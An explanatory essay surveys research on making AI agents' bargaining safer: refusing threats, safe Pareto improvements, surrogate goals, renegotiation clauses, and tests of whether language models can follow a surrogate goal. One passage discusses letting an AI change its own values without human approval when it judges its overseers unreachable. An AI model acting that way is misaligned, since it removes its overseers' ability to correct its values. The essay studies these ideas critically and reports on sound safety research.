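An updateless driver who plans to dare no matter what the other car does has in effect adopted a policy of refusing threats. An AI agent could adopt that policy for every threat it might face, or judge each threat when it comes. It could also answer threats as it usually does but change in advance what happens when a negotiation fails.

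*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits all three. Suppose Ben sells his vegetables through an AI agent, and Ada threatens to pay for adverts attacking his farm unless the agent withdraws from the local market. The market is worth 60 to either of them. The adverts would cost Ada 20 and do Ben 100 of damage.

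### Refusing every threat

An agent that judges each threat when it comes will give in if it thinks Ada is more than 60 percent likely to carry it out, because the expected cost of refusing is then more than the market is worth. This protects Ben against idle threats, but it also gives Ada a reason to visibly commit to carrying out her threat, because the agent will then give up the market and she will gain 60.

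If Ada knows that the agent never gives in, she has no reason to make a threat, which can gain her nothing and may cost her 20. Ben therefore keeps the market and nobody pays for adverts. The agent has to adopt this policy beforehand, because once Ada has made a threat she is bound to carry out, refusing it looks like a mistake.

A policy of refusing may not deter Ada. She may not have heard of it or may not believe it, she may have committed to her threat before she learned of it, or she may want to show her next victim that she follows through. If a share s of threateners go ahead regardless, Ben loses 100 × s on average by refusing, while an agent known to give in loses 60 every time. Refusing is better as long as s is below 0.6. If the adverts could do 1,000 of damage instead of 100, s would have to be below 0.06, so the policy is least reliable against the most destructive threats.

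The agent could make the exception discussed earlier for threateners who became unyielding before they knew about it. But it would then have to find out when and why each one became unyielding, which may be impossible.

### Threats that look like offers

A policy of refusing threats also needs a definition of a threat. In the earlier example, Ada threatened to close her sluice, which would have cost Ben 5 a week and her 1. If closing it would instead let her use the water herself and gain 1 a week, she is offering to sell the water, and any price between 1 and 5 a week would leave them both better off than closing the sluice. If Ben mistakes the offer for a threat and refuses, she closes the sluice, and he loses 5 a week while she gains 1, a combined loss of 4.

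Ada says the same thing in both cases, and she may be the only one who knows what the water is worth to her. If she knows that Ben refuses threats and accepts offers, she has a reason to make her threat look like an offer, perhaps by planting a crop that barely makes the water worth using. Even two parties who know all the facts may disagree about what each is entitled to, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did.

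Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage here in changing how bad failure would be, rather than committing to refuse. The agent then doesn't have to work out whether Ada is likely to make a threat or would be justified in making one. Unlike a commitment to refuse, this change also doesn't harm her, so she has less reason to try to commit first.

### A cheaper way to fail

Suppose two equally strong sides want a prize of 100, and a war between them would destroy 80 of it. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 20, so each expects 10. They could agree beforehand that if their negotiations fail, they will simulate the war and give the prize to the simulated winner. If this costs 10 in all, each expects 45. Both sides also gain when their strengths are unequal. A side with a 70 percent chance of winning would expect 63 instead of 14, and its opponent 27 instead of 6.

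Neither side has to change its demands. If one asks for 60 and the other accepts 40, they divide the prize as they would have without the agreement. The agreement changes the outcome only if their demands clash, and then both are better off. It is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

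An even split would give them 50 each, which is more than 45. But if each expects the other to back down and accept 40, neither will settle for 50. A simulated war doesn't require them to agree on what is fair or on who would have backed down. They do have to agree on the simulation, which may be difficult if each believes it is the stronger side.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the general idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to negotiate better than its parliament. A country without an army would be at the mercy of a country with one, so by default both commissions raise armies. They then face these payoffs, with Aliceland's listed first.

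| | Bobbesia demands the desert | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands the desert** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can improve on this without predicting what the commissions will do. Each can instruct its commission to raise no army, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions still act on the payoffs in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. But if both demand the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3.

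This argument assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or in the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption determines who will demand the desert. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same reasoning to someone who chooses a game for two friends to play. Whether Chicken is better for them than a sure $5 each depends on how they would play it. But doubling every payoff in Chicken and adding 4 makes both friends better off however they play, as long as no payoff was −4 or lower.

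It is reasonable to assume that a program that acts only on the payoffs in its instructions will play similar games alike. The assumption is less reasonable for human negotiators, who may be bolder because they know no army backs the demands.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An owner gives an agent an extra goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the extra goal to a honeypot.

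Ben could make his agent mind Ada burning 20 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending 20 on adverts. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent withdraw. If the agent refuses to withdraw and she burns the money, Ben loses nothing. The next table assumes that Ada always makes her threat and carries it out whenever the agent refuses.

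| How often the agent gives in | Ben's average loss if she threatens adverts | Ben's average loss if she threatens to burn money | Ada's average gain from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 percent of the time | 72 | 42 | 36 |
| Never | 100 | 0 | −20 |

The surrogate goal doesn't help an agent that always gives in, because Ada never has to carry out her threat. It helps most when the agent always refuses and Ada carries out the threat anyway, which is the risk of refusing. An agent can therefore combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing threats. But the surrogate goal cannot deflect someone who wants to hurt Ben for its own sake.

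In this version Ada has no reason to prefer burning money. Ben could make the agent less willing to give in to threats of adverts, but that would change how it handles ordinary threats if Ada hadn't heard of the surrogate goal or didn't understand it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a milder alternative, in which the agent is just as likely to give in when Ada threatens to burn 19 as when she threatens to spend 20 on adverts. She would then save 1 whenever she carried out the threat, which should be enough to make her switch to threatening to burn money.

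If the surrogate threat is too cheap, Ben pays for it in the negotiations. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this as a bargain over a payment R to the threatener. Let T be the harm that the target's agent sees in the threat, C the cost of carrying it out, and α the threat's credibility, between 0 and 1. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes

(αT − R)(αC + R), so R = α(T − C)/2.

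If T is 100, C is 20 and α is one half, the payment is 20. If the agent considered burning only 10 just as bad, the payment would rise to 22.5. If Ada had to burn more than the adverts cost, she would keep threatening adverts. Ben therefore needs to know roughly what adverts would cost her. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information as one of two main obstacles.

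Ada must also be able to verify that the agent cares about the burned money. Otherwise she will expect it to ignore a threat to burn money, and will threaten the farm as before.

### When cheaper conflict makes demands bolder

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and agents that can settle a conflict with little loss may likewise demand more. For example, suppose the two AIs that could each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource are dividing the prize of 100, and that they now fight over it if both lock in their demands.

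| | Chance that each locks | Chance of a conflict | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real war, worth 10 to each | 1/4 | 6% | 47.5 |
| Simulated war, worth 45 to each, demands unchanged | 1/4 | 6% | 49.7 |
| Simulated war, worth 45 to each, demands adjusted | 1 | 100% | 45 |

The simulated war helps only if the AIs go on bargaining as if the war were real. Once they take into account that it is less harmful, an AI that expects the other to lock would rather fight the simulated war and get 45 than accept 40. Both then lock every time, and they end up worse off than when they risked a real war. The agreement is "safe" only in the sense that it improves the outcome of any given pair of strategies. Its existence can still lead the agents to choose different strategies.

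An agent that foresees this may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might reassure it. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart has agreed to the simulated war, so the counterpart can't worsen its position by agreeing. Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to make the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse to take part.

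An AI might demand 60 from everyone because it expects most of them to accept simulated wars, though it would have demanded only 50 from an AI it knew would refuse. This demand satisfies participation independence because it is the same for everyone, but it makes a real war more likely when the AI meets one that refuses. The Center has not settled whether agents need the stricter condition. There seems to be a good case for it if many agents are likely to refuse simulated wars, since a plan to make conflict less harmful could otherwise cause additional real wars.

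### Adopting a surrogate goal in time

The timing of a surrogate goal matters for the same reason. If Ben first gives his agent the goal and then lets it decide how to respond to threats, it minds the burned money as much as the adverts, so it has no reason to become stubborn. But if Ben chooses the responses himself, he will tell the agent never to give in to Ada's new threat, because he knows that burned money can't hurt him. Her average gain from that threat then falls from 36 to −20, so she goes back to threatening adverts.

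In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore argues that a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. Whoever sets the demands should already have a stake in the threats that follow. The problem could arise long before any negotiation, because an owner who planned to add a surrogate goal in ten years could spend those years training an AI to bargain harder than the owner would otherwise dare.

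Hasty commitments can also rule out a surrogate goal. In an example from the agenda, developers try to keep an AI under control by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed all the humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human, and thinks this would add very little risk. That may be too optimistic, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether a change to its values was a surrogate goal and whether its overseers were out of reach.

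Waiting can also be dangerous. If one agent commits before another, the second may no longer have a reason to join a safe Pareto improvement. The Center also warns that teaching AIs to be wary of early commitments could make them delay commitments that would have made conflict safer.

### Do agents have a reason to take part?

A change that would benefit everybody can still fail if each agent must decide separately whether to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for agents that act through programs able to read one another, as in a program equilibrium. Each agent can add a renegotiation clause to its program. The program then first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both clauses specify the same better outcome, the programs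 carry out that outcome. Otherwise they follow the original plans.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation clauses, they make the same demands, but after a clash each tries to take control without using the device. This outcome is still bad, but it is better for both than the device going off.

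DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent does at least as well by adding some such clause, under three conditions:

- The agents can read one another's programs exactly.
- They choose their programs independently of one another.
- Each is certain that the others will not treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

If the other program has no matching clause, it responds as if this program had none either, so nothing changes. If it has one, both sides get a better outcome. Unlike a standard equilibrium analysis, the proof doesn't require the agents to predict each other correctly, so it covers agents that clash because each wrongly expected the other to yield.

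They still have to name the same better outcome, which could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both owners get nothing.

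Suppose each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot but announces a set of outcomes it would accept after a clash. It can safely include the third slot, because this gives the other owner only 1, the same as giving way completely, so the other assistant has no reason to insist harder. Offering a coin toss between the first two slots would be riskier. The toss is worth 2 to each owner, so an assistant that would otherwise have given way might insist on its favourite slot in the hope of getting the toss.

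DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if every agent reasons like this, and none expects others to punish it for adding such harmless offers, each gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. They also show that agents can't in general be sure of more. In the meeting example, the guaranteed payoff is 1.

This guarantee can be very weak. If two sides can divide a prize of 100 in any way, each side's worst efficient payoff is 0, because giving the whole prize to the other side is efficient. If each side expects 10 from a war, both already expect more than 0, so the theorem does not guarantee them a simulated war instead. The guarantee matters most when conflict would be worse than total surrender, as with the doomsday device.

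The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, also warns that agents may not be able to read one another's programs in detail, and might judge by cruder signs, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all. The published procedure also makes its fallback offer to any agent that uses the same type of program, however aggressively that agent bargains, so the Center thinks the offer should be conditional.

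### Promises that others can check afterwards

A surrogate goal is hard to verify because others have to know what the agent really cares about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements that need only promises about behaviour, which others can check afterwards. A court or reputational risk could then enforce the promises. Such improvements would suit people and governments as well as programs.

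In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, they share control, and if both send navies, they fight. Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but by default neither does, because international outrage would leave it worse off.

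Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the countries first play a "token game". Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they have agreed in advance what they will do for each pair of answers.

| What the countries write | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

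Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4.) The countries reach these payoffs by choosing at random among joint actions, some of which they would never have taken separately. If only the first writes "navy", for example, both claim the whole seaway, and a public lottery decides which one sends its navy. The first does so with probability 2/3. A country gets 8 if it sends its navy and −1 if the other does, so on average the first gets 5 and the second gets 2. If both write "navy", they fight half the time and share control the other half.

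The formula changes every payoff in proportion, so the countries have the same incentives as before. Neither has a new reason to write "navy", even though both know that a clash will now do less damage. Demands rose in the earlier example because the simulated war improved only the result of a clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises not to take certain actions, which they call disarmament, and promises that depend on what each side would have done by default. If every side can prove what it would have done, such promises can improve any game that might otherwise end wastefully. But proving what one would have done may be as hard as proving what one cares about.

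### How often is there room for improvement?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They then used a computer to search each game for several types of safe Pareto improvement.

| What the players can agree on | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
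|---|---|
| Giving their delegates different goals | 6.4% |
| A single outcome | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game with side payments | 46.3% |

Side payments make by far the largest difference, but in 33 percent of all games they allow only one player to gain, while the other neither gains nor loses. Both can gain in about 13 percent of games with payments and 8 percent without. A player that gains nothing may ask for a share, but giving it one sometimes changes the players' incentives. Payments also give the players more to argue about when several improvements are possible.

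These percentages are weak evidence of how often the method would help in real conflicts, because real payoffs are not random. Wars and crashes usually hurt both sides badly, which leaves more room for improvement. But the game of Chicken shows that the method may not help even when conflict is very harmful. Suppose two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Every outcome except the crash has the highest possible total, 6. Side payments therefore can't make one driver better off in any of those outcomes without making the other worse off, and no token game can raise only the crash payoff without changing the drivers' incentives.

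Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The drivers write down their moves instead of making them. If both write "dare", they both actually swerve and pay the outsider 24 between them, which leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed. They sell the outsider this promise beforehand. In equilibrium, each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, so the promise is worth 24/36, or 2/3, and each driver receives 1/3 whatever happens. Nobody crashes, but the drivers have as much reason as before to avoid writing "dare". The outsider must not be able to influence the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the sale price before they choose, since they could infer from it what the outsider expects.

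### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal, in this case preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The models answered each threat 20 times so that the researchers could compare how often they gave in.

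They tried four methods: explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt, training a model on suitable answers, and dividing the task into three steps, both with and without extra training for the second step. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then answers the rewritten threat in a new conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, so it can't reason that burning money would do no real harm.

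Training matched the models' usual responses most closely, and the three-step method came a close second. A simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, to check that the models didn't start protecting money in these too. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason before answering, and training changed them by about 9. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. It worked badly with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

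The models were from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably follow the instructions better. By default, some seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers first changed the prompts to prevent both.

In these tests, the models could only give in or refuse. A real target might also reply to hostile adverts with adverts of its own, and the matching response to burned money is unclear. The study also had no opponents that chose whom or what to threaten, so it doesn't show whether such opponents would switch to threatening the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much each kind of threat lets other agents extract from an agent, which could show whether a surrogate goal makes an agent easier to exploit.
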